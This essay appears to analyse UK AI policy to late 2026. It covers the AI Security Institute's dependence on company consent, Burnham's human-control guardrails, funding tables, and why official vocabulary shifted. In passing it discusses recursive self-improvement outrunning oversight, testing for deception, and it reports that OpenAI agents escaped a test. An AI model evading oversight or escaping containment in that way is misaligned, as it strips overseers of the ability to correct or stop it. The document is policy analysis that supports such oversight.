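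The committee suggested five remedies that might all be needed together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, or that a company would act if AISI's assessment differed from its own.

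The committee's case for stricter rules was partly economic. Citing OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trusted AI enough to use it. Ministers had argued much the same when they promised "safe and ethical" AI in 2017, but the committee wanted to build trust through legal duties, whereas May's government had relied on an advisory body.

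### The letter from AISI's directors

On 29 November AISI's directors sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks from AI, which he published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and did not know whether it could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI produces stronger models "without any human involvement".

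In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds an even better one. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its first model, and each model halves the time it takes to build the next. The second model takes six months, the third takes three, the fourth takes six weeks, and the fifth is ready just over 23 months after the company began. Outside testers need four months for each model. They finish testing the first at month 16 and the second at month 22, so they have tested only two models when the fifth is ready.

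This result depends heavily on the assumption that the fifth model is no harder to invent than the first. If each model needs twice as much research as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every model takes 12 months and the testers keep up easily. The directors could therefore be fairly sure that AI was speeding up research today and still not know whether research would keep accelerating.

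They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might outrun people's "ability to oversee and control" it if development continued on its present course. They also warned that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The two warnings are connected, because faster progress would matter less if the methods for checking models also worked on much stronger ones.

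Some of the certainty in the public debate came from outside the letter. The Straits Times attributes to the letter a line that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham makes this remark himself, between two quotations from the letter.

### Burnham's four guardrails

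Burnham read from the letter, including the words "highly uncertain", on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons select committees question the prime minister. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published that afternoon, quotes him as saying without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Elsewhere, the release quotes him as saying more cautiously that "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment.

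A more important change in wording concerns human control. The directors defined recursive self-improvement as AI building better AI without human *involvement*, while the release describes systems that could build themselves without human *control*. Either can exist without the other. A chemical plant can run overnight with nobody on the floor and still be under control if an alarm will wake an engineer who can shut it down. Someone who approves hundreds of software changes a day without understanding them is involved but controls very little. AISI's warning about control was a separate sentence in the letter, with its own expression of doubt. The headline of Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, went further by changing the subject from how companies might develop AI to how AI might operate in general.

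Burnham proposed four "guardrails" as the basis for an international agreement, and explained them a little further to the MPs.

| Guardrail | What Burnham added before the MPs | Related gaps in the committee's list |
|---|---|---|
| AI "does what we want", and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene | There must be control "at every level" | Containment, power to halt deployment |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Both governments and the public need this information | Incident reporting |
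| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The experts might be embedded in the companies | Access to models, verification |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Models should be concentrated "in the hands of good actors" | Irreversible release |

Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. They did cover many of the same subjects, but the committee wanted legal powers and duties where Burnham offered principles. In his statement, Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The guardrails don't include the committee's points about acceptable risk, compensation or whistleblowers.

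The guardrails also do not define who "we" are. If engineers want to stop work on a model because it behaved strangely in a test, but their managers overrule them, humans are still literally in control because the managers decided to continue. The committee's "power to restrict or halt deployment" lets the government decide in such a case. Burnham came close to that position when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but he did not give the government such a power.

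Burnham hoped to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The release does not specify whether the compact would be binding. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and would share its expertise with other countries. Burnham hoped to conclude the compact at the November 2027 summit, but he thinks a tipping point is near and admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. The earlier work on standards might help.

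At home, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Cabinet committees settle policy that crosses departments, and AI policy had crossed them more than ever since Burnham dissolved DSIT in July and divided its work. The committee could provide some of the coordination that critics of that decision had feared would be lost. It is responsible for both growth and safety, so Burnham will have to choose between them when they conflict.

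Much of the release concerns cyber attacks by people. The previous week, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. This is evidence of growing misuse, though some of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for AI. It is only weak evidence about whether AI systems will escape control, which was Burnham's main subject.

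### "Safety" as the goal, "security" in the name

Ministers mostly used "safe" to describe people in the February 2025 press release that announced AISI's new name. In Burnham's release, they applied it to the technology again. The guardrails are to "keep AI safe", AISI's expertise will help ensure "the safety of frontier AI models", and the compact is about "AI safety". The release also mentions people's safety, in a passage about cyber defence. Apart from the phrase "cyber security", "security" appears only in names, such as those of the cyber bill and the institute.

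Burnham credited Rishi Sunak with founding "the AI Security Institute", using its new name although Sunak had called it the AI Safety Institute. On its home page, the institute describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". In October, the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) still used the government's definition of safety from the Bletchley summit, which covers deliberate harm as well as accidents.

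That definition is broad enough to include Burnham's fourth guardrail, which is about misuse and public benefit. "Human control" is only part of what he called safety, though he put it first.

### What "control" covers now

Under AISI's founding paper of 2023, scientists were to test for loss of control by checking models for abilities such as deception, so that they could warn the government. The government wanted to ensure that the UK was "not caught off guard by progress at the frontier of AI". Three years later, Burnham's office wrote that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". AISI had done its job by warning the prime minister, but the pace of progress still surprised the government.

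Burnham's "control" covers more than those tests did. It includes both what a finished model can do and whether people can follow what a company is doing when AI carries out much of its research. It also requires that AI "does what we want", whereas the founding paper looked for dangerous abilities and tendencies. An agent that books a flight to the wrong Birmingham has not done what its user wanted, but nobody at AISI in 2023 would have called this a loss of control. Read literally, Burnham's phrase extends "control" to much milder failures, which makes it an example of Fearnley and Habli's vertical concept creep.

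The wider meaning has an advantage, because the ability to notice a problem and step in would help with ordinary failures as well as deliberate evasion. An AI system can cause a disaster without deceiving anyone, and someone who watches only for evasion may miss a serious ordinary fault. But "AI does what we want" cannot be the whole of safety, because a fraudster's chatbot may do exactly what the fraudster wants, so Burnham also needed the guardrail about bad actors.

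### Too much alarm, or too little law?

Some people were already saying in September that the companies were exaggerating. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote that the debate ranged "from the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype'" ahead of companies selling shares to the public. Jones thought governments should step in either way, with a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to make its products sound powerful. AISI's directors have no shares to sell, so their letter is better evidence than a company's warning, although AISI relies on the companies for access to their models.

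Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), a response to Anthropic's warning that September, argued that people should take the warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". The point about entrenching labs is a good objection to Burnham's wish to concentrate models in the hands of good actors, because someone has to decide who the good actors are, and the obvious candidates are the few companies that already lead the field. But open release also has a drawback, since nobody can reverse it.

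Burnham told MPs that his intervention came partly from talks with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, as well as from AISI and other leaders. Onwurah had already raised concerns about closeness to industry in her September letter. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's 2025 plan for AI, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

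Other critics thought the measures too weak. In late September, Brakel (2026) responded to the heads of state on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. Burnham's guardrails, two months later, contained no such limit. They would let a company continue recursive self-improvement as long as people could monitor it and intervene.

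Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A body that needs a developer's invitation to test a model has to stay on good terms with that developer. Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would really accept these principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were worried and had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company can want rules in general and still resist a requirement to publish embarrassing information.

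The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, dealt with harms that better control would often not prevent. This committee of MPs and peers had heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and recognises faces in public without consent. It wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm, the test ministers had set out in the 2023 white paper. It also complained that powerful developers could pass liability on to their customers.

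In most of these cases the AI is doing what somebody wants. A prison service can monitor its profiling tool, understand it and switch it off at any time, and still treat prisoners unfairly. The prisoners need a right to challenge the decision and a regulator able to enforce that right, and Burnham's guardrails provide neither.

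## How budgets and mandates moved with the words

Since 2018, UK ministers have set up or renamed five bodies to deal with AI and its risks. All five were part of a government department, and none could legally compel a company to do anything. Their budgets and staff numbers differed far more.

| Body | Stated purpose | Money | Staff | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), 2018 to February 2024 | Advise on safe and ethical innovation; from 2021, put data and AI policy into practice | £2.5 million for 12 months from early 2019 | 29.9 in March 2023 | None |
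| Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, February 2024 to January 2025 | Develop tools for the responsible adoption of AI | Part of DSIT's budget | 32.9 in March 2024 | None |
| Office for AI, 2018 to February 2024 | Deliver the Sector Deal and coordinate AI policy | Part of its departments' budgets | Civil servants | None |
| Foundation Model Taskforce, later Frontier AI Taskforce, April to November 2023 | Help Britain build and adopt foundation models; later, evaluate risk at the frontier | £100 million, announced as an initial sum | One frontier AI researcher in June 2023, then rapid hiring | None |
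| AISI, under both names, since November 2023 | Test advanced AI and inform the government about its risks | £240 million for the four years from April 2026, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff by 2026 | None |

The figures in the table measure different things. CDEI's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs it had £2.5 million for the next year, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). AISI's £240 million comes from DSIT's annual report and accounts (2026) and averages £60 million a year, which is 24 times CDEI's early budget without adjusting for inflation. The taskforce's £100 million is the amount announced, and it was meant for more than safety research.

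The staff numbers for CDEI and its successor unit come from a DSIT minister's written answers (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). They cover every grade and count part-time staff as fractions. For AISI, DSIT gave only the number of technical staff, so the difference in total size between AISI and the other two bodies is greater than the table suggests.

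Part of this gap comes from the kind of work each body did. CDEI mostly needed staff to consult, read and write. AISI's average budget is almost £600,000 a year per technical employee, far more than a salary. But that budget also pays for the computing power and outside specialists needed to test advanced models, and for grants to other researchers. A government that cared equally about biased software and dangerous models might still spend more on the models.

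DSIT grouped AISI's work with online safety and cyber security under the heading "technology you can trust". The only key indicator it listed under that heading was the percentage of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That percentage would not necessarily have changed even if AISI had made advanced AI much less dangerous.

### How CDEI became a departmental unit

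When the UK government consulted on CDEI in June 2018, it promised to establish the Centre in law as soon as possible, calling this "critical in building the Centre's long term capacity, independence and authority". Without an Act of Parliament, a minister could change CDEI's purpose with a statement. An Act would have fixed that purpose, and later ministers would normally have needed new legislation to abolish the Centre.

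Liam Byrne, then Labour's digital spokesman, objected in November 2018 that CDEI had no statutory basis for its independence. UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* quotes his warning that a body which "simply writes voluntary codes" would not stop algorithms from turning old injustices into new ones. Eight years later, a committee chaired by Byrne found that AISI had no statutory powers to access models.

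Taylor was less worried, telling the Science and Technology Committee in February 2019 that a law would not make "the blindest bit of difference" because the board would act independently anyway. CDEI could only advise, but he promised to criticise ministers in public if they ignored its advice. He conceded that, until there was a law, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. He hoped for legislation early in 2020.

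Ministers gave up the plan in September 2021. In a written statement, the government said that CDEI should now concentrate on "operationalising government's data and AI policy", and that its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for that. CDEI would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department, although ministers had promised three years earlier to lay its annual report before Parliament.

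The argument for the new role was sensible. By 2021 organisations had plenty of ethical principles for AI and much less practical help in applying them, and CDEI was already running pilots with councils and in recruitment and social care. But a team that carries out a minister's policy is badly placed to criticise it. Taylor was right that CDEI did not need a law to speak freely while ministers wanted an independent adviser, but without one it had no legal protection once they wanted something else.

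CDEI lost the rest of its independence in 2023, when DSIT fully absorbed it. Its advisory board's terms ended that September, and the government told Parliament that CDEI would instead draw on "a broader pool of expertise" from across DSIT. A former senior official, quoted in Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*, had assumed at the start that CDEI would get a statutory footing or move outside the department, and said its mission had become less clear under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state.

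In the same month, the Frontier AI Taskforce gained its own advisers, several of them from national security. By the autumn of 2023, ministers were looking to this group for outside advice on AI. The timing does not prove that it replaced CDEI's board, since that board's terms were fixed.

CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024, but its remit did not change, as Murray later confirmed. The 2017 Budget, as quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, had already announced CDEI as a body that would "lay the foundations for AI adoption".

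The unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 officials divided it among other teams, as they explained in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, listed where its work went:

- The Government Digital Service took responsible use of AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and technology for protecting privacy.
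- The AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and a prize for AI research.
- A team working on digital inclusion took research into public attitudes.

Most of the work therefore continued, but Parliament can no longer easily follow it. When an MP asked how many people now did the unit's former work, Murray gave no number. He replied that the unit had been a distinct directorate, that DSIT had disbanded it, and that its functions had no direct equivalent in the Government Digital Service. If ministers halved the effort on algorithmic bias, no published staff figure would show it.

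### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, where David Leslie wrote the 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety, is a charity outside government, but it relies heavily on public research money. The UK government's 2018 Sector Deal listed £42 million for it from a public research council and £30 million from partners including Intel and the chip designer Arm. By 2025 its main public grant was £100 million over five years.

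In July 2025 Peter Kyle wrote to the institute's chair that defence and national security should be at the core of its work, and that the government might review its longer-term funding. A minister cannot rewrite a charity's purposes, but Kyle could influence the institute's work through its funding. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave. The institute had already begun to concentrate on fewer and larger projects, so the letter explains the shift towards defence better than it explains the decision to narrow the institute's work.

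The institute had already worked with the armed forces and intelligence agencies for years. Ministers could reasonably want a national institute to help with national needs, particularly as the war in Ukraine had made military software more urgent. Still, this was the third such decision in seven months. In January DSIT had divided up CDEI's successor, and in February Kyle had announced that AISI would not focus on bias. Each decision may have been defensible alone, but together they left fewer public bodies with the staff and freedom to study whether AI treats people fairly.

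Kyle changed AISI's name, but most of its work carried on. Someone following only the names would have missed the pressure on the Turing Institute, which kept its name throughout, though that pressure may have affected more researchers than AISI's renaming did.

### What the money paid for

Ministers have announced money for AI under many labels, and the larger sums usually include several purposes.

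| Label and date | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Sector Deal, 2018 | Up to £0.95 billion | Research, skills, business support; includes money from industry and universities |
| Taskforce, 2023 | £100 million | Building and adopting foundation models, and making them safe |
| "Responsible AI" projects, 2024 | £2 million | Research on education, policing and the creative industries |
| AI research hubs, 2024 | £90 million | Nine hubs, mainly for applying AI, and a US partnership on responsible AI |
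| AISI, 2025 | £240 million | Testing and research over four years |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million at its launch | AISI's grants for alignment research, partly with other funders' money |
| AI assurance fund, 2025 | £11 million | New ways of checking AI systems |
| Research computers, 2025 | £1 billion | A twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI |
| Sovereign AI, 2025 | Up to £500 million | Support for British AI companies |
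| Budget, 2026 | £500 million | Testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |

The Sector Deal's total combined £603 million in new money with £342 million from existing budgets. Some of the new money came from businesses and universities rather than the government. The deal put £93 million into robots for dangerous workplaces, many times CDEI's budget, but the purpose was to develop useful machines. If ministers had published only a total for "safe AI" that included this money, the government might have looked much more interested in the safety of AI systems than it was.

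Little money went specifically to work labelled "responsible". PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024) reported the £2 million for responsible AI projects and the £90 million for the hubs, which were to support the use of AI in fields such as healthcare, science and mathematics. An official could describe all of it as spending on responsible AI, because the hubs' money also supports the American partnership, but the projects that examine responsible use received about a forty-fifth as much as the hubs.

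Spending on AISI is easier to identify. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, DSIT received £2 billion to carry out the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's share was £240 million, or 12 per cent. The same settlement paid for Sovereign AI, which backs British companies, and for more computing power, to which DSIT says it committed £1 billion. Ministers planned to spend about four times as much on computing power as on AISI, and up to twice as much on Sovereign AI as on AISI.

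DSIT (2026) reported that the budget of the unit that pays for digital programmes would rise by £150.3 million in 2026 to 2027, mostly because of the computers and Sovereign AI. The increase in that one year was two and a half times AISI's average annual budget.

Spending on computers can also support safety research, since a researcher can use the same machine to design a medicine, train a chatbot or study why a chatbot deceives its users. Britain also had a real shortage, with 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity in early 2023, as the AI Now Institute noted in a critical history of the government's AI strategies. Computers are also expensive, and a safety team ten times larger would not necessarily find ten times as many problems. The totals still show that ministers kept funding growth after they took up "AI safety", and that they gave growth more money than safety.

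AISI has also made many small grants. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. Feryal Clark, the minister who launched the fund, hoped that research on misuse and on protecting critical systems would raise public confidence and so increase AI adoption.

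### The 2026 Budget

The 2026 Budget is the hardest to sort by label. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, listed four investments under the heading "AI Security":

| Investment | Sum | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million | 40% |
| AISI | £120 million | 29% |
| A centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | 17% |
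| A National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |
| Total | £415 million | 100% |

The press report *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gave a total of more than £600 million for the whole AI package, which also includes British chip design and another £60 million for Sovereign AI. The £130 million in the headline is the combined funding for the two cyber projects.

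On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office gave a different total in its release about keeping humans in control of AI: £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury's items for AISI and cyber defence add up to £250 million. Including biosecurity, which the release did not mention, brings the total to £415 million, leaving £85 million unexplained. Less than a quarter of the £500 million was for AISI, the institute that tests whether people can control AI.

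The new money for AISI was still a large increase. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier £240 million, it raises AISI's average budget by half, from £60 million to £90 million a year.

Some of the support for biosecurity comes from the companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting into it. This gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies it may need to regulate, even though the laboratory is separate from AISI. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, though, and the laboratory needs good models to detect biological threats.

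The July 2026 reorganisation reduced a similar conflict by separating AISI, which tests models, from the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in AI companies. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the unit went to the new business department. The two bodies no longer share a minister, although Burnham's Cabinet committee still covers both.

### Which came first, the word or the money?

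If official wording guided spending, a new term should be followed by new money for what it describes. The phrase "safe and ethical" led to the creation of CDEI, with only £2.5 million for a year, while the larger sums in the Sector Deal went to research and business.

Ministers decided to keep funding AISI's work before they put "security" in its name. In January 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, they agreed to maintain and expand its research. It was renamed in February and received £240 million in June, which DSIT described as "continued investment". The new name may still have made the budget easier to defend to the Treasury.

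The taskforce's initial £100 million was in place before its name and work changed. In September 2023 UK Parliament heard that the money was for a taskforce to help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI", although by then the taskforce had a new name and worked mainly on risk. The initial sum was still the same £100 million, so anyone who counts £100 million for "AI adoption" in April and another £100 million for "frontier AI safety" in September has counted it twice.

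The Treasury announced its funding package on 24 October 2026 under the heading of security, as protection from "hostile threats". Five weeks later Burnham's office cited the Budget in support of human control of AI. The claim is partly fair, because AISI's share pays for research on control, but ministers had chosen most of the projects to deal with hackers and disease.

Several renamings changed very little. CDEI kept the same remit when it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and its staff went from 29.9 about a year before the change to 32.9 soon after it. Ministers dropped the name "Office for AI" in February 2024 but kept the office's work inside DSIT, UKAuthority reported. AISI also changed little when it was renamed, though it stopped working on bias.

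Renaming a body generally affected its budget less than decisions about its purpose, which ministers often made at a different time. CDEI's mandate changed in 2021, for example, but its name did not change until 2024. The Turing Institute came under pressure to change its work without being renamed.

### Why AISI needs the companies' consent

AISI has no legal right to see a model, and existing regulators cannot obtain a model on its behalf because their powers cover particular uses of AI. An unreleased model is also stored on the developer's own computers, usually in the United States. AISI therefore negotiates access with each company.

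Under this arrangement, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the summer of 2026 and, according to DSIT, had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Cooperation can also give testers help that an unwilling company could withhold while still complying with a law requiring access. To measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon, testers may want a version that the company has not trained to refuse. They may also need the company's engineers to explain how the safeguards work.

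The weakness became obvious in September 2026, after the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

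The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That matters when an evaluation has to fit between the end of training and a release date, because outside testers given three weeks with a model would have only four days left.

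An Act could make AISI permanent and protect it from the kind of decline that CDEI suffered, but still give it no right to see a model. The 2018 plan for CDEI had the same limit. AISI needs a separate power for access, and the government would need another to act on the test results. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, raised the second issue in May 2026, in an exchange recorded by UK Parliament. She complained that AISI's testing before release had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

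The example is a little unfair to AISI, because ordinary sexualised images were never its main concern and Ofcom enforces online safety law. But the point still applies to the dangers AISI does study, because the company decides whether to release the model.

In October 2026 the government began to seek wider powers. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a clause that ministers had added to their proposals for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith read the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November, and Burnham was still asking companies to cooperate.

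Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also do more work that does not require early access. It could help British assurance firms by developing Inspect, its free software for testing models, and by advising the government on what to require when it buys AI. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen AISI's mandate and could overstretch its technical staff. This would also bring AISI closer to the assurance work that CDEI started in 2021, but it would not replace early access, because testing software is of limited use without a model to test.

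Even a law would have limits. Parliament could fine a company that refused to let AISI test a model, or keep the model off the British market. But it would be much harder to make an American company hand over an unreleased model that the American government had asked it to withhold. The company could delay its British launch, and people elsewhere could use the model to attack British hospitals before AISI had seen it.

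## Competing explanations of the changes

After Theresa May's government promised "safe and ethical" AI, ministers changed their main terms for AI policy and its risks four times, to "pro-innovation" in 2021, "frontier AI" in 2023, "security" in 2025 and "control" in 2026. When they gave a reason, they usually said the new term described the work better, which does not explain the timing of each change.

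Historians, lawyers, journalists and critics of the policy have suggested five causes for the changes, and several may have combined. Each cause would be expected to produce a different kind of new word at a different time.

| Explanation | When new words should appear | What the words should be like |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI and visible incidents | Soon after a new ability or an accident | Specific to the new danger |
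| New prime ministers and ministers | Soon after a change of office, with little change in between | Suited to the new leader's other policies |
| A distinct position after Brexit | When the EU proposes rules, or when Britain has a chance to lead | Unlike the EU's |
| Alignment with the United States | After a change in Washington, or just ahead of one | Close to American terms, or free of those American officials dislike |
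| Influence of companies, advisers and existential-risk researchers | After meetings, appointments or grants | Close to these groups' own writing, or helpful to their aims |

### Advances in AI and visible incidents

Ritchie and colleagues treat OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the turning point for 2023. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within months and made people doubt that rules for particular uses of AI would be enough. Ian Hogarth also pointed to the technology in the taskforce's second progress report. In a passage quoted in *On the UK Summit*, he expected that in early 2024 a few companies would finish training models that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities".

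The dates only loosely fit the explanation that new models prompted the change. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, ministers still thought it too early to regulate such models, and in April they set up a taskforce mainly to spread their use. They turned to safety in June, three months after GPT-4 came out, so they changed their minds about models that already existed.

Better models partly explain the change in 2025. OpenAI had rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so ministers had good reason to stress weapons. But better models do not explain why AISI should stop looking for bias, which those models could still show.

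The explanation that ministers were responding to developments in AI fits 2026 best. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and ministers' October definition of loss of control describes what the agents did. The explanation fits 2021 worst, because models were improving then too, which should have made ministers more cautious, if anything.

Governments also chose different words for the same models. EU legislators wrote about "general-purpose AI models" with "systemic risk", and the French hosts of the 2025 summit preferred "action". Advances in AI can explain why ministers needed a new word, but not why they chose a particular one.

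### Changes of prime minister and minister

Each of the four changes happened under a different prime minister, which makes this explanation look strong.

| New word | Prime minister, and start of term | When ministers adopted it | Time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pro-innovation" | Boris Johnson, July 2019 | July 2021 | 24 months |
| "Frontier AI" | Rishi Sunak, October 2022 | September 2023 | 11 months |
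| "Security" | Keir Starmer, July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 months |
| "Control" | Andy Burnham, July 2026 | October to November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

Three of the four changes came within a year of a new prime minister taking office. But Britain changed prime ministers so often that these years made up about 39 per cent of the time between November 2017 and November 2026. If the four changes had come at random, at least three would have fallen in them about one time in six, so coincidence can't be ruled out.

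New leaders often began by using their predecessors' language. In his first months as prime minister, Johnson asked the United Nations whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", and called Britain "a global leader in ethical and responsible technology". Ritchie and colleagues regard "pro-innovation" as a new label for the "agile" regulation that May had wanted.

Burnham's first AI announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, was about growth. He wanted AI "to power a new industrial revolution" and took up human control only in the autumn. His minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had already dealt with AISI in a more junior post under Starmer, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). In April 2026 Narayan described policy much as ministers had in 2023, but in October he warned about loss of control.

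Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, also stress continuity. They say Conservative and Labour governments spent three years building up the same expertise. But the change of government helps explain the growth plan of January 2025. Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and had ruled out raising taxes on working people, so it needed a cheap way to improve public services. This explains the emphasis on opportunity better than it explains the word "security".

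### A distinct position after Brexit

Ministers themselves gave Brexit as the motive for "pro-innovation" regulation. In July 2021 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, introduced a plan for digital regulation by writing that Britain had "a fresh opportunity to set the global path" now that it had left the EU. The European Commission had published its draft AI law three months earlier. In the foreword to the 2023 white paper, Michelle Donelan also wrote that leaving had made Britain "free to establish a regulatory approach" of its own.

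However, the vote to leave the EU did not immediately change the vocabulary. May's government chose "safe and ethical" after the referendum, and in 2018 the European Commission was also planning an "ethical and regulatory framework". The 2021 strategy still promised "the most trusted" system of governance, a year after the EU published a white paper on "excellence and trust".

Brexit is a better explanation for Britain hosting the 2023 summit than for the government's use of the term "frontier". Sunak wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) called the summit "something of a coup", since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain lead. Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026) is less flattering, arguing that hosting discussions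 was the only role left to Sunak because Britain had let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 and had no foundation models of its own. On either account, Sunak needed a subject on which Britain could lead, but it did not have to be frontier AI.

The wish for a global role is a poor explanation for the two later changes. In January 2025 Starmer promised "a distinctively British approach", separate from both the American and the European one, but a month later his government moved closer to American language. Burnham took up the word "control" after other countries' heads of state had used it, though his plan to lead the negotiations does fit the wish for a global role.

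### Alignment with the United States

Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer writing in Opinio Juris, argues that Britain turned away from AI safety in 2025 to follow new American priorities. Ritchie and colleagues write more tentatively that AISI was "perhaps" renamed to match the language of American allies, and that its basic objectives stayed the same. Neither account cites a minister or official who gave this reason.

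Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. "AI safety" had already become a partisan term. Kara Frederick, a conservative policy specialist who went on to work for Trump, called it "radioactive in some very conservative circles". On 11 February Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name three days later.

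Vance's speech probably came too late to cause the change, because a department would struggle to choose a name, brief its partners and prepare an announcement in three days. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also dates Hogarth's appointment as chair of the "AI Security Institute" from 10 February, the day before Vance spoke. This is weak evidence, because officials updated the register after the announcement and may have applied the new name retroactively.

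Britain also cannot have copied the American renaming, because the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after Kyle's announcement.

Ministers could still have acted on what they expected from Washington, since they had had three months after the election to consider it. The wording of Kyle's press release gives this explanation some support. It ruled out a focus on freedom of speech, which AISI had hardly studied. That would be odd to announce unless somebody was worried about it, as American conservatives were. An executive order of January 2025 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

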